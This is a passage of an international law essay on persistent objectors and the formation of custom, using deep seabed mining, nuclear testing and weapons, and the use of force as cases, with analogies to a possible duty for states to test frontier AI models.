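Heller argues that a coherent version of the doctrine of specially affected states would give poorer states considerable power over custom. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, counts both the countries that provide humanitarian relief and those whose people need it as specially affected by the rules on relief. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) reports that the Indian scholar B. S. Chimni groups the doctrine with the persistent objector rule as a tool that mainly serves the Global North. Sulaiman thinks poorer states can use the doctrine for their own ends instead.

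Governments disagreed about specially affected states in their 2018 comments. Israel and the Netherlands wanted the Commission's conclusions to call the practice of these states indispensable and give it more weight than that of other states. Israel added that a complete lack of practice by these states should count as evidence that no rule existed. China said that any country, big or small, rich or poor, could qualify as specially affected if it had "a concrete interest in and actual influence over" the making of the rules. The influence condition is in tension with including small states, because large states usually have more influence.

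The Commission compromised between the two camps. A 2014 draft conclusion had mentioned specially affected states, but the Commission dropped the reference. Its 2016 commentary called their participation "an important factor" and used the term only in a footnote. The United Nations commentary of 2018 moved the term into the main text and changed "important" to "indispensable", with the caveat that power does not determine which states are specially affected. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 23rd meeting* (2018), Israel welcomed the stronger wording that October, while South Africa said that military and economic power were irrelevant.

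The commentary does not settle whether specially affected states can veto a rule. If they can, they hardly need to claim an exemption as persistent objectors. An article on Völkerrechtsblog about wartime reprisals separates blocking a rule from being exempt from it. It argues that American and British dissent weighs against any general ban forming, whether or not either country could claim an exemption. Judge Sture Petrén supported the veto view in his 1974 dissent in a case about Iceland's fishing limits. He thought that constant protests from the states whose fleets fished in distant waters were enough to prevent a rule allowing exclusive fishing beyond twelve miles.

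Within about a decade, 200-mile zones were law. That does not prove Petrén wrong, because by 1977 the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had all claimed 200-mile fishing zones of their own, and their protests had lost most of their force as a result. The United States and China could weaken their position on AI in the same way if they made testing compulsory for their own developers without making clear that international law did not require it.

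## Deep seabed mining: the United States and the common heritage principle

Potato-sized lumps of ore called polymetallic nodules lie on the deep ocean floor, many of them outside any country's waters. One field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, covers 4.5 million square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. By one estimate it holds more nickel, cobalt and manganese than all known reserves on land. Under the common heritage principle, these minerals belong to humankind as a whole, and nobody may mine them except under an international regime.

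Part XI of the Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this principle into detailed rules for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the treaty calls the Area. According to *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025), no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and nobody may acquire rights to its minerals outside the Convention's rules. The treaty also created the International Seabed Authority to control mining and share the financial benefits fairly. The United States has never joined the Convention and is now preparing to license mining on its own.

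### From the 1970 vote to the 1994 agreement

In December 1969 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that told states not to exploit the deep seabed until an international regime existed. A year later it voted for the Declaration of Principles, which proclaimed the seabed's resources the common heritage of mankind and stated that the future regime would govern all mining. No state voted against the Declaration.

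The American representative explained that the regime, once agreed, would settle what "common heritage" meant. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *May the United States Unilaterally Conduct or Regulate Activities in the Area*, infers from this that the United States knew the regime would apply to every state. He cites the American scholar Jon Van Dyke, who thought that a generally accepted treaty could establish a seabed regime even for non-parties. The US government reads its vote more narrowly, as support for an idea that other states could not give legal content without American consent.

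Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as a stopgap while negotiations on the Convention continued. The act treats mining as a freedom of the high seas and lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies. In Section 1402, Congress disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed and encouraged the Secretary of State to negotiate a treaty that would legally define the common heritage principle. It also affirmed American support for the 1970 Declaration, so both sides cite the act.

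In 1982 the United States and three other states voted against the Convention. The American delegation called the seabed regime "purely contractual in character", meaning it bound only the parties. It added that American support for General Assembly resolutions did not amount to acquiescence in the common heritage concept "as having any effect on the lawfulness" of mining. Reagan refused to sign, citing major problems in the mining provisions.

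NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, all in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. That year the United States also agreed with Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to coordinate their separate mining plans. The commission preparing for the Convention's entry into force refused to recognise any such arrangement, and developing countries called it wholly illegal.

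The industrial states then won most of what they wanted. A 1994 agreement dropped production limits and compulsory transfers of mining technology, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. President Clinton signed the agreement, and the other seven governments in the 1984 arrangement all became parties to the Convention. Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each supported joining, but the Senate never gave its consent. The United States was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998 and has been an observer since.

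### The executive order and The Metals Company

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters. The order does not mention the Authority. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to NOAA for two exploration licences and a commercial mining permit. The company's grievance was that the Authority, which has issued 31 exploration contracts, has never finished the rules that would allow mining. The Authority had missed targets of 2020 and 2023 for doing so.

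Leticia Reis de Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, replied that the Convention's ban on unilateral exploitation binds all states, including those outside the treaty. Nearly 40 states supported her statement, according to an article on Völkerrechtsblog. The European Commission agreed with her, and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that the American move "violates international law". China also has a commercial interest in the existing regime. It holds more exploration licences than any other country, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing document (2026).

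The company remains involved in both systems. Two of its other subsidiaries hold Authority contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and the areas it wants from NOAA overlap substantially with their contract areas. In July 2025 the Authority began an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their contracts. The two subsidiaries sued the Authority in June 2026 at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* explains that on 18 July the judges declined to suspend the inquiry but ordered the Authority to follow due process. Days later the Authority's council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract by five years. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the council again failed to agree on the mining rules and would resume work on them in March 2027.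 Forty-five countries now want a moratorium or a pause on deep seabed mining.

The American process has moved faster. In March 2026 The Metals Company replaced one of its applications with a combined request for an exploration licence and a mining permit, and in August NOAA announced that the request contained all the required information (*Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026). The request covers about 65,000 square kilometres, up from roughly 25,000 in the April 2025 mining application, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

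Two other American developments have less to do with the common heritage principle than they seem to. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announces a suit by conservation groups over NOAA's certification of the company's other exploration application. The groups complain that the agency withheld documents from the public, which is a question of American procedure. In November the government auctioned two mining leases off American Samoa. That seabed is within US jurisdiction and outside the Authority's control, as Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) acknowledges despite opposing the sale.

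### Whether the principle is customary

*U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8* (2025), delivered to the Authority's assembly, argues mainly that Part XI never became custom. It contends that states take part in the Authority because a treaty entitles and obliges them to, so their conduct cannot show *opinio juris*. It adds that if Part XI were custom, non-parties would have a customary right to be members of the Authority, a right nobody has ever recognised.

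The argument about treaty parties is strong and follows the reasoning of the *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment. The Convention has 170 parties, so few states remain outside it whose behaviour could be evidence of a customary rule. Their restraint is also ambiguous. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, only the US government is known to accept applications to mine international waters. But commercial seabed mining has not begun anywhere, and for decades it was too expensive to attempt. Under the *Lotus* judgment, abstaining does not by itself show that a state feels obliged to abstain.

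The protests of 2025 are better evidence, because a treaty duty can explain why France or China would not mine without the Authority's approval, but not why they would tell a non-party that the same ban applies to it. Governments that say this are asserting a rule of general law. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho also answers the membership objection by accepting that custom does not include an organisation's internal procedures and claiming only that it forbids states to mine on their own.

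That answer leaves a difficulty, because a non-party could then mine lawfully only by joining the treaty. Custom would in effect compel a state to accept an institution it had refused to join. The United States can fairly argue that governments should need very clear evidence before inferring such a rule. Its opponents can reply that a common heritage any outsider may mine is not common in any useful sense. The speaker in an Environmental Law Institute presentation thought a tribunal would probably find the American position unlawful. That seems the likelier result, though no court has ruled on it.

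### Testing the exemption

In its July 2025 statement, the United States did not use the words "persistent objector", but it claimed that its practice and statements had been clear and consistent for over 40 years. James Kraska, an American law professor, argues that the United States would be exempt even if the common heritage principle were customary law, and treats the 1980 act as the cornerstone of its objection. Edwin Egede, a Cardiff law professor, responds to Kraska in *2025 Executive Order on Seabed Mining* and calls the United States an inconsistent objector. Egede sits on the Authority's legal and technical commission but writes in a personal capacity.

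Whether the United States objected in time is unclear, because nobody has established when the rule formed, if it did.

| When a ban on unilateral mining became custom | What the United States had done by then | Likely effect on its claim |
|---|---|---|
| With the 1970 Declaration | Voted for the Declaration, leaving the meaning of the principle to a later treaty | Objected too late, unless its explanation counts as an objection |
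| Between 1982 and 1994 | Passed its own mining law, voted against the Convention and issued licences | Objected in time, but had to keep the objection up |
| After 1994 | Signed the revised deal, and three presidents supported joining | Undermined its objection while the rule was forming |
| Not yet | Renewed its objection in 2025 | Needs no exemption |

Of the possible dates, 1970 is the least likely for the principle to have become customary law. The Declaration was non-binding, it left the regime to be negotiated, and hardly any practice existed. Early American support therefore did not by itself defeat the claim to be a persistent objector. But it made the later objection harder to interpret, because the United States had endorsed the principle and then rejected a particular version of it.

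American statements differ on whether the objection to the institution was also an objection to the principle. The 1982 statement rejected both Part XI's elaboration of the common heritage and any legal effect of "the concept itself". It was public and addressed to the other governments, so it met the conditions of clarity and communication. Reagan, by contrast, objected to particular provisions. The 1994 agreement fixed many of them and reaffirmed in its preamble that the Area is the common heritage of mankind. Egede argues that the United States never disagreed with the principle, and finds no evidence that the Senate withheld consent because of it.

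The American case is weakest on the requirement to maintain the objection. In 2016, during talks on a treaty about marine life in international waters, the US delegation wrote that it supported "application of the concept of the common heritage of mankind" to the Area's minerals, and that the Convention clearly articulated the concept. The delegation was trying to keep genetic resources out of the principle, but in doing so it conceded that the principle applies to minerals. The United States later signed the resulting treaty, which requires its parties to be guided by the common heritage principle.

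The American defence is that supporting a treaty as policy does not mean accepting its rules as custom. A deputy secretary of state testified in 2007 that the United States did not include deep seabed mining among the parts of the Convention it accepted as existing law, and an official digest repeated this in 2010. No state can be bound by the 1994 agreement without also joining the Convention. The United States also kept renewing its licences under the 1980 act, although Cavalcanti de Mello Filho gives the renewals little weight because the holders did no work at sea. Lockheed Martin, which holds the two surviving licences, told the Senate in 2012 that investors needed clear legal rights under the Convention.

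The outcome depends on how strict a court would be. By Green's standard, the 2016 remark alone ended the exemption if the rule already existed. The International Law Commission's slightly looser test probably gives the same result, since three presidents sought to join the regime. The Court was much more lenient towards Peru in the *Asylum* case. If the United States did lose its exemption, its 2025 statements cannot restore it, because it would then be a subsequent objector. Washington would therefore be safer arguing that no rule exists than claiming exemption from one.

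Cavalcanti de Mello Filho also argues that the common heritage principle is a peremptory norm, in which case even a perfect objection would fail. He relies partly on a Convention article that forbids the parties to make agreements departing from the principle. That article is a promise among the parties, so it is little evidence of what binds states outside the treaty. The Commission's illustrative list of peremptory norms does not include the principle, and Egede shares the view that it is peremptory but chose not to rest his case on it.

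Even a valid exemption would cover only the ban on mining outside the regime. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the duties to prevent marine pollution and to assess environmental impact before mining are separate customary rules that bind the United States, partly because of its own practice. According to Duke Law (2026), the ocean lawyer Coalter Lathrop warns that licensing could endanger other American interests. The United States relies on custom for the navigation rights set out in a Convention it has not joined, so those rights would be at risk if other governments started choosing which parts apply to which states.

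### A rule made before the technology

Most states that supported the 1970 Declaration had no prospect of mining the deep seabed. They had nothing to lose from a ban on unilateral mining and were promised a share of the proceeds, while the few countries with suitable companies stood to lose the freedom to mine on their own terms. The majority could therefore adopt the principle years before anyone was able to violate it. The states that expected to have the technology resisted, first through their own laws and the 1984 arrangement, and then by bargaining.

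This order of events weakens the rule as custom, because a state's support is better evidence of *opinio juris* when the rule burdens that state. A promise not to mine is stronger evidence from Japan or Germany than from a country with no mining company. Most governments' support for a duty to test frontier AI models would be weaker evidence for the same reason, since they could endorse it without testing anything at home. An objector would also have more practice to cite on AI than the United States had on seabed mining in 1982, when it had no commercial mining. Developers in the United States and China already build and release frontier models, so their governments can point to existing practice while any rule is still forming.

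The resisting states did better by bargaining than by relying on an exemption, since the 1994 agreement gave them most of what they had asked for. But bargaining also left a record of American support for the common heritage principle, and opponents now quote that record. A frontier AI power that helped design an international testing regime and then declined to join it would have the same difficulty, unless it stated throughout that it was negotiating a treaty and not acknowledging a duty.

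## Nuclear testing and nuclear weapons: how far the nuclear powers held off a ban

Governments adopted the common heritage principle before anyone could mine the deep seabed, but efforts to ban nuclear weapons began only after the United States had used two of them. By the end of 1964, five major powers had tested nuclear weapons. States without the weapons have since argued that custom forbids both testing and using them. The nuclear powers have almost stopped testing, mostly without accepting that custom requires them to stop, and they have so far prevented any specific customary ban on use.

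### French tests in the Pacific

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article by an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, links the treaty to protests over the health and environmental effects of testing. The three governments could accept the ban because they had already tested widely and could continue underground. France and China were years behind and refused to join. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until October 1980. France tested in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972.

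Australia and New Zealand sued France in May 1973. As the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) records, Australia asked for a declaration that further atmospheric tests were "not consistent with applicable rules of international law" and for an order to stop them. Australia could not invoke the 1963 treaty because France had never joined it, so it argued that the ban on atmospheric tests had become custom and bound every state, and that fallout landing on Australian soil without consent violated its sovereignty.

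France looked like a good candidate for persistent objector status. It had rejected the treaty from the start, kept testing, and told Australia that its tests were lawful. But it never argued this before the Court, because it refused to take part in the proceedings. Its ambassador wrote that the Court was "manifestly not competent". In June 1973 the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand while the case was pending, but France carried out two more series, in mid-1973 and mid-1974. In January 1974 it also withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

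### A promise that bound France

In 1974 French officials began to announce that France's atmospheric nuclear tests were ending. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of both judgments, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, the president's office stated on 8 June that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. The president repeated this in a letter to New Zealand's prime minister and at a press conference. The foreign minister gave the same message to the UN General Assembly, and the defence minister gave it to journalists.

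On 20 December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France. It reasoned that a state that intends to be bound can create an obligation for itself by a public declaration, even if no other state replies, accepts or gives anything in return. Other states may rely on the declaration, so good faith requires the state to keep its word, and France could not reconsider whenever it liked. The Court concluded that Australia and New Zealand had obtained what they wanted and that the dispute had disappeared, so it never ruled on whether custom banned the tests.

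Many lawyers found this reasoning strained. The French statements read more like announcements of a plan than promises, and both applicants had told the Court that the statements did not rule out further atmospheric tests. France had also never accepted that any rule required it to stop. The Court acknowledged this but held that it did not matter, because the obligation came from the statements, not from custom.

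Later decisions kept the doctrine narrow. Mali's president had told a reporter that his government would accept an African commission's decision on a border even if the line ran through his capital. In 1986 the Court refused to treat the remark as binding. The International Law Commission concluded in 2006 that a declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and that in case of doubt it should be read narrowly. When France announced in 1995 that it would resume underground testing in the Pacific, New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The Court refused, by twelve votes to three, because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

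A frontier AI power that stayed outside a customary duty to test models could still bind itself in this way. If its president publicly declared that no developer in the country would release a model above a specified capability level without a government test, other states could argue that the declaration was legally binding. General remarks about the importance of safety would create no obligation.

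### What individual judges thought about custom

The Court avoided the question of custom, but several of its members addressed it. Judge Petrén, who had supported a veto for the fishing powers in the Icelandic case five months earlier, voted with the majority and wrote that no customary ban existed. He thought that a powerful Chinese atmospheric test was enough to disprove one, and that it was unrealistic to ignore the attitude of the world's most populous state. Population seems a poor reason, since it has nothing to do with nuclear testing. A better one is that China was among the five states that tested, and three of the others had given up atmospheric tests only by treaty.

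Petrén also observed that most of the countries where fallout landed had not protested to the testing states that the law was being broken. He did not regard General Assembly resolutions as a substitute for such protests. This is a useful warning for countries that expect harm from AI accidents elsewhere, because expressing concern in a resolution is different from telling another government that it has broken the law.

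Judge André Gros of France thought that Australia, the applicant, could not condemn French tests as illegal after accepting those of its allies. Australia had approved of and taken part in British and American atmospheric tests, as the American scholar William W. Bishop noted in his digest of the case. Judge Louis Ignacio-Pinto of Dahomey (now Benin) had written in 1973 that anxiety about radiation did not establish a higher law limiting every state's freedom to test.

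Four of the six dissenters wrote jointly that the existence of a customary ban was a genuine legal question and that the Court should have heard full argument on it. They added that Australia had asked for a ruling on whether the tests were lawful, and that a French promise about future tests was no substitute. Judge Federico de Castro of Spain, who dissented separately, preferred a simpler basis for the claim. He compared fallout to noxious fumes drifting from a neighbour's land, which the neighbour must stop. On his reasoning, France had the same duty whether or not a special rule on nuclear tests existed, so objecting to a new rule would not have helped it.

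### The 1996 test ban and its missing ratifications

Underground testing continued for another two decades. The Soviet Union tested for the last time in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China stopped in July 1996. By then negotiators in Geneva had nearly finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, including those underground.

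The negotiating conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. It objected that the treaty did nothing about existing arsenals and could not enter into force without India's ratification. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states, chosen because they had nuclear reactors, have all ratified it.

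The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. The ninth state is Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023 but kept its signature, saying it wanted to match the American position. The US Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the number of parties to 179.

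India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but according to the head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, fewer than a dozen took place in the past three decades.

This restraint came under strain on 30 October 2025, when President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department does not test warheads, and later statements by senior officials left it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The next day the United States cast the only vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the test-ban treaty (CTBT). In its *Explanation of vote* (2025),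 it said that several paragraphs conflicted with American policy or were under review, and that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification".

Early in 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that seismic data from that day are inconclusive. Inspectors could have visited the site if the treaty were in force. At the end of September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the accusation against China, since setting off a small explosion in a large underground space can muffle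 it. By October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). The United States had still not resumed explosive nuclear testing.

### Custom or policy

The practice of not testing is general enough for a customary rule. North Korea is the only state known to have tested since 1998, and the Security Council condemned its tests. In resolution 2310 (2016), the Council also reaffirmed a global norm against test explosions. When the United States accused Russia and China of testing, both denied it and neither claimed a right to test, which also points towards a rule.

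It is harder to establish what these states accept as law, because most of them already have a duty not to test that does not depend on custom. A state that signs a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before the treaty enters into force, unless it has made clear that it will not join. The five powers recognised in September 2016 that a test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT, and Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) treats their statement as acknowledging an existing obligation of all 188 signatories. As with the parties to the seabed regime, the signatories' restraint therefore shows little about custom. There would be better evidence of custom if they told India or Pakistan, which never signed, that general international law forbade them to test.

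Governments also tend to describe their restraint as a choice, usually calling it a "moratorium", which implies that a state may end it. The European Union used that word in August 2026 when it asked all states to continue the pause, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the moratorium as voluntary and now in doubt. Washington and Moscow have each threatened to test if others do. Some legal rules also allow a state to respond in kind to a breach, but these threats fit a mutual policy of restraint at least as well as a legal duty.

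The evidence probably supports a customary ban on atmospheric tests, which no state has carried out since 1980 and no government now defends. A ban on all nuclear explosions has probably not become custom. If it had, the United States would have difficulty claiming exemption, because it signed the treaty, joined the five-power statement, sponsored the Security Council's resolution and did not claim a legal right to test in its 2025 explanation of vote. It also probably remains subject to the duties of a signatory, because the phrase "not currently" is not a clear statement that it will never join.

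India has a better claim. It opposed the treaty while it was still being negotiated, announced that it would not sign then or later, and tested less than two years afterwards. It has not tested since, but it describes its moratorium as voluntary, which should preserve its objection, as the British statements on reprisals preserved Britain's.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight governments sent written statements. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France all argued that no rule banned the weapons as such. The Court answered on 8 July 1996 in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, voting separately on each part of its answer. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive and universal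 ban on nuclear weapons in custom or in treaties.

Supporters of a ban argued that the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 showed a sense of legal duty. The nuclear powers answered that the circumstances that would justify using the weapons had fortunately not arisen, and that they had always reserved the right to use them under the policy of deterrence. Deterrence works by convincing an enemy that a nuclear attack would bring a nuclear reply. A state that maintains submarines, plans and doctrines for that reply signals that it thinks it may lawfully use the weapons in some situations. The Court noted that the international community was profoundly divided on what the non-use meant, and it declined to infer a legal duty from it.

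The General Assembly's resolutions were the other main evidence. In 1961 the Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons violated the UN Charter and was a crime against mankind, and it had repeated this position almost every year. But the 1961 resolution passed by only 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, and many states voted against or abstained on several later ones. The Court found that the resolutions showed deep concern but fell short of establishing *opinio juris*. It also noted that the 1961 resolution applied general rules of law to nuclear weapons, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban already existed.

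The International Court of Justice described the obstacle to a ban as a tension between a "nascent opinio juris" and a continuing strong attachment to deterrence. By using the word "nascent", the Court made a concession to the majority of states, implying that a rule might be forming. Thirty years later, the pattern of votes in the UN General Assembly has hardly changed. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists the results of the full Assembly's votes on that year's texts.

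| Subject of the 2025 resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the 1996 test-ban treaty | 176 | 1 | 3 |
| Follow-up to the 1996 advisory opinion | 127 | 35 | 16 |
| Support for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| A convention banning the use of nuclear weapons | 116 | 50 | 11 |

Repeating a resolution does not strengthen it much if the same group opposes it every year. The first row concerns a rule that nearly all nuclear-armed states can accept, at least in principle, while the others concern one that they and their allies reject.

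The nuclear powers had held off a specific ban on their weapons, but they remained subject to older, more general rules. The Court held unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with the humanitarian law of armed conflict, which protects civilians and forbids unnecessary suffering. It added, by the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that their use would generally violate that law. But it could not decide whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake.

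The judges also agreed that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. It argued that this duty was customary law and so bound even India and Pakistan, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Court dismissed the cases in 2016 because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to the three governments beforehand, so no legal dispute existed when it sued. Whether the duty is customary law remains undecided.

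### Five powers and their allies

Judge Stephen Schwebel, the American vice-president of the Court, dissented because he thought the Court should have said more about when use is lawful, but he agreed that no specific ban existed. He wrote that deterrence was not the practice of "a lone and secondary persistent objector". Five major powers, all permanent members of the Security Council, had followed it for nearly fifty years, with the support of allies who relied on their protection. In his view, this practice prevented the rule from coming into existence, rather than merely entitling those states to an exemption. He made a similar point about Assembly resolutions passed over lasting and significant opposition.

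Three judges rejected the finding that no comprehensive ban existed, and each wrote a dissent. Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka argued that the policies of five states out of 185, however influential, were not enough to create custom. His argument partly misses the point, because the nuclear powers needed only to show that other states had failed to create a custom banning nuclear weapons, not to create one allowing them.

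Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana gave a stronger answer. He questioned why the states that own nuclear weapons should count as specially affected by a rule on their use. A nuclear war could destroy any state, so he thought the rule affected all states equally. He also argued that the principles of humanitarian law already made the weapons unlawful when the nuclear age began. If that was right, the five powers were objecting to a rule that already bound them, and their later practice could not undo it. His argument depends on whether general principles covered the new weapons from the beginning. On that question the Court was closer to him than Schwebel was, since it found nuclear use generally unlawful.

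Shi Jiuyong, the Chinese judge, voted with the majority but disagreed with its treatment of deterrence. He thought deterrence was a policy that the law should regulate, and that it had no significance for the formation of custom. He noted that the states relying on it were a small part of the international community, and that giving their practice undue weight was contrary to the sovereign equality of states. A judge does not speak for his government, but China could find this embarrassing if it later argued that its own practice should decide whether a rule on frontier AI exists.

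Schwebel's argument has become the usual explanation of the result, and it fits a small group of powers that agree with one another. But it relied on allied support as well as on the rank of the five nuclear powers. Many governments without nuclear weapons were protected by an ally's and voted accordingly. An AI power that objected to a duty to test AI models while its allies endorsed one would look much more like the lone objector Schwebel had in mind. It might still prevent a rule from forming, but only because few states build frontier models.

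### The 2017 treaty

The states that wanted a ban on nuclear weapons eventually negotiated one without any of the states that have them. On 27 October 2016, a UN General Assembly committee voted by a large majority to open negotiations the following year. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026) gives the campaigners' account of that vote. In July 2017, the negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The treaty bans the development, testing, possession, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons, and it entered into force in January 2021. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists 74 parties and 95 signatories as of October 2025.

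On the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they would never join it and would not accept any claim that it "reflects or in any way contributes to" customary law. NATO adopted the same position that September. In October 2018 Russia and China joined the three states in declaring that the treaty would not bind any of the five, did not contribute to custom and set no new standards. India and Pakistan issued similar statements when the treaty entered into force.

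These statements are a model for a government that wants to object well. The governments spoke before anyone could plausibly claim that the treaty had become custom, used legal language, addressed the whole world, and have repeated the point since. They also pursued both of an objector's aims, denying that the treaty contributed to custom and stating that it would not bind them. The United States did neither when it cited a policy review in its 2025 vote on nuclear testing.

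Supporters of the treaty can reply that governments do not control whether their opponents' practice creates custom. If nearly every other state joined and told the nuclear powers that all use was illegal, a 2017 declaration could not by itself prevent a rule from binding the rest of the world. Far fewer states have joined. The parties also had no nuclear weapons to give up when they joined, so their compliance is weak evidence of custom, as it was for most supporters of the seabed regime.

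The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a declaration by consensus and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but left its long-term funding open. The nuclear powers had still not joined. Their objection covers any new law the treaty might create, but it does not exempt them from humanitarian law, which bound them before 2017. To answer the treaty's claim that any use of nuclear weapons would violate humanitarian law, they would have to defend a particular use on its facts.

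## The use of force: breaking, reinterpreting or objecting to a rule

Powerful states have broken the general ban on using force many times, but they usually argue that it allows what they did. No major power claims to be a persistent objector to the ban, and governments almost never announce in advance that it will not bind them, the way the nuclear powers did with a ban on nuclear weapons.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The Charter makes two exceptions, for force authorised by the Security Council and for self-defence, which Article 51 preserves as an "inherent right" "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also use force to help another state under attack, which lawyers call collective self-defence. Any state acting in self-defence must immediately report its actions to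 the Security Council. Customary law also requires force in self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, so a government has to exhaust peaceful alternatives first.

Although nearly every state has joined the Charter, the parallel ban on force in customary law became decisive in 1986 because of a condition the United States had attached to its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

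### The American reservation

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing government, and for mining its harbours. The United States had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction with a reservation that excluded disputes arising under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty party affected by the decision was also a party to the case. Washington said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, none of which was a party to the case. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the court held by eleven votes to four that the reservation applied, so it could not rule on whether the United States had violated the UN Charter.

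The United States argued that this ended the case because the Charter had absorbed the customary rules on force, leaving the Court nothing to apply. The International Court of Justice answered that a customary rule survives beside a treaty rule even when the two have the same content. It also found that the Charter and customary rules on force differed. Custom, for example, does not require a state to report its self-defence to the Security Council, although a failure to report may suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

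The American argument also supplied evidence against the United States, because its lawyers had written that Article 2(4) "is customary and general international law" to show that the two bodies of law were identical. The International Court of Justice did not treat this as enough, because two parties cannot settle what custom is by agreeing about it. It looked for *opinio juris* mainly in states' support for General Assembly resolutions, above all the Declaration on Friendly Relations of 1970. It examined very little of what states actually did, and lawyers have criticised it for that ever since.

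In 1965 the United States voted for an Assembly declaration against intervention in other states' affairs, but called it "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The 1970 declaration repeated the essentials and described them as basic principles of international law. The Court noted in its judgment that the United States made no similar statement about the 1970 text. A government that objects to one AI declaration by disclaimer would need to repeat the disclaimer when a later text presents the same content as law.

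### Why an excuse can confirm a rule

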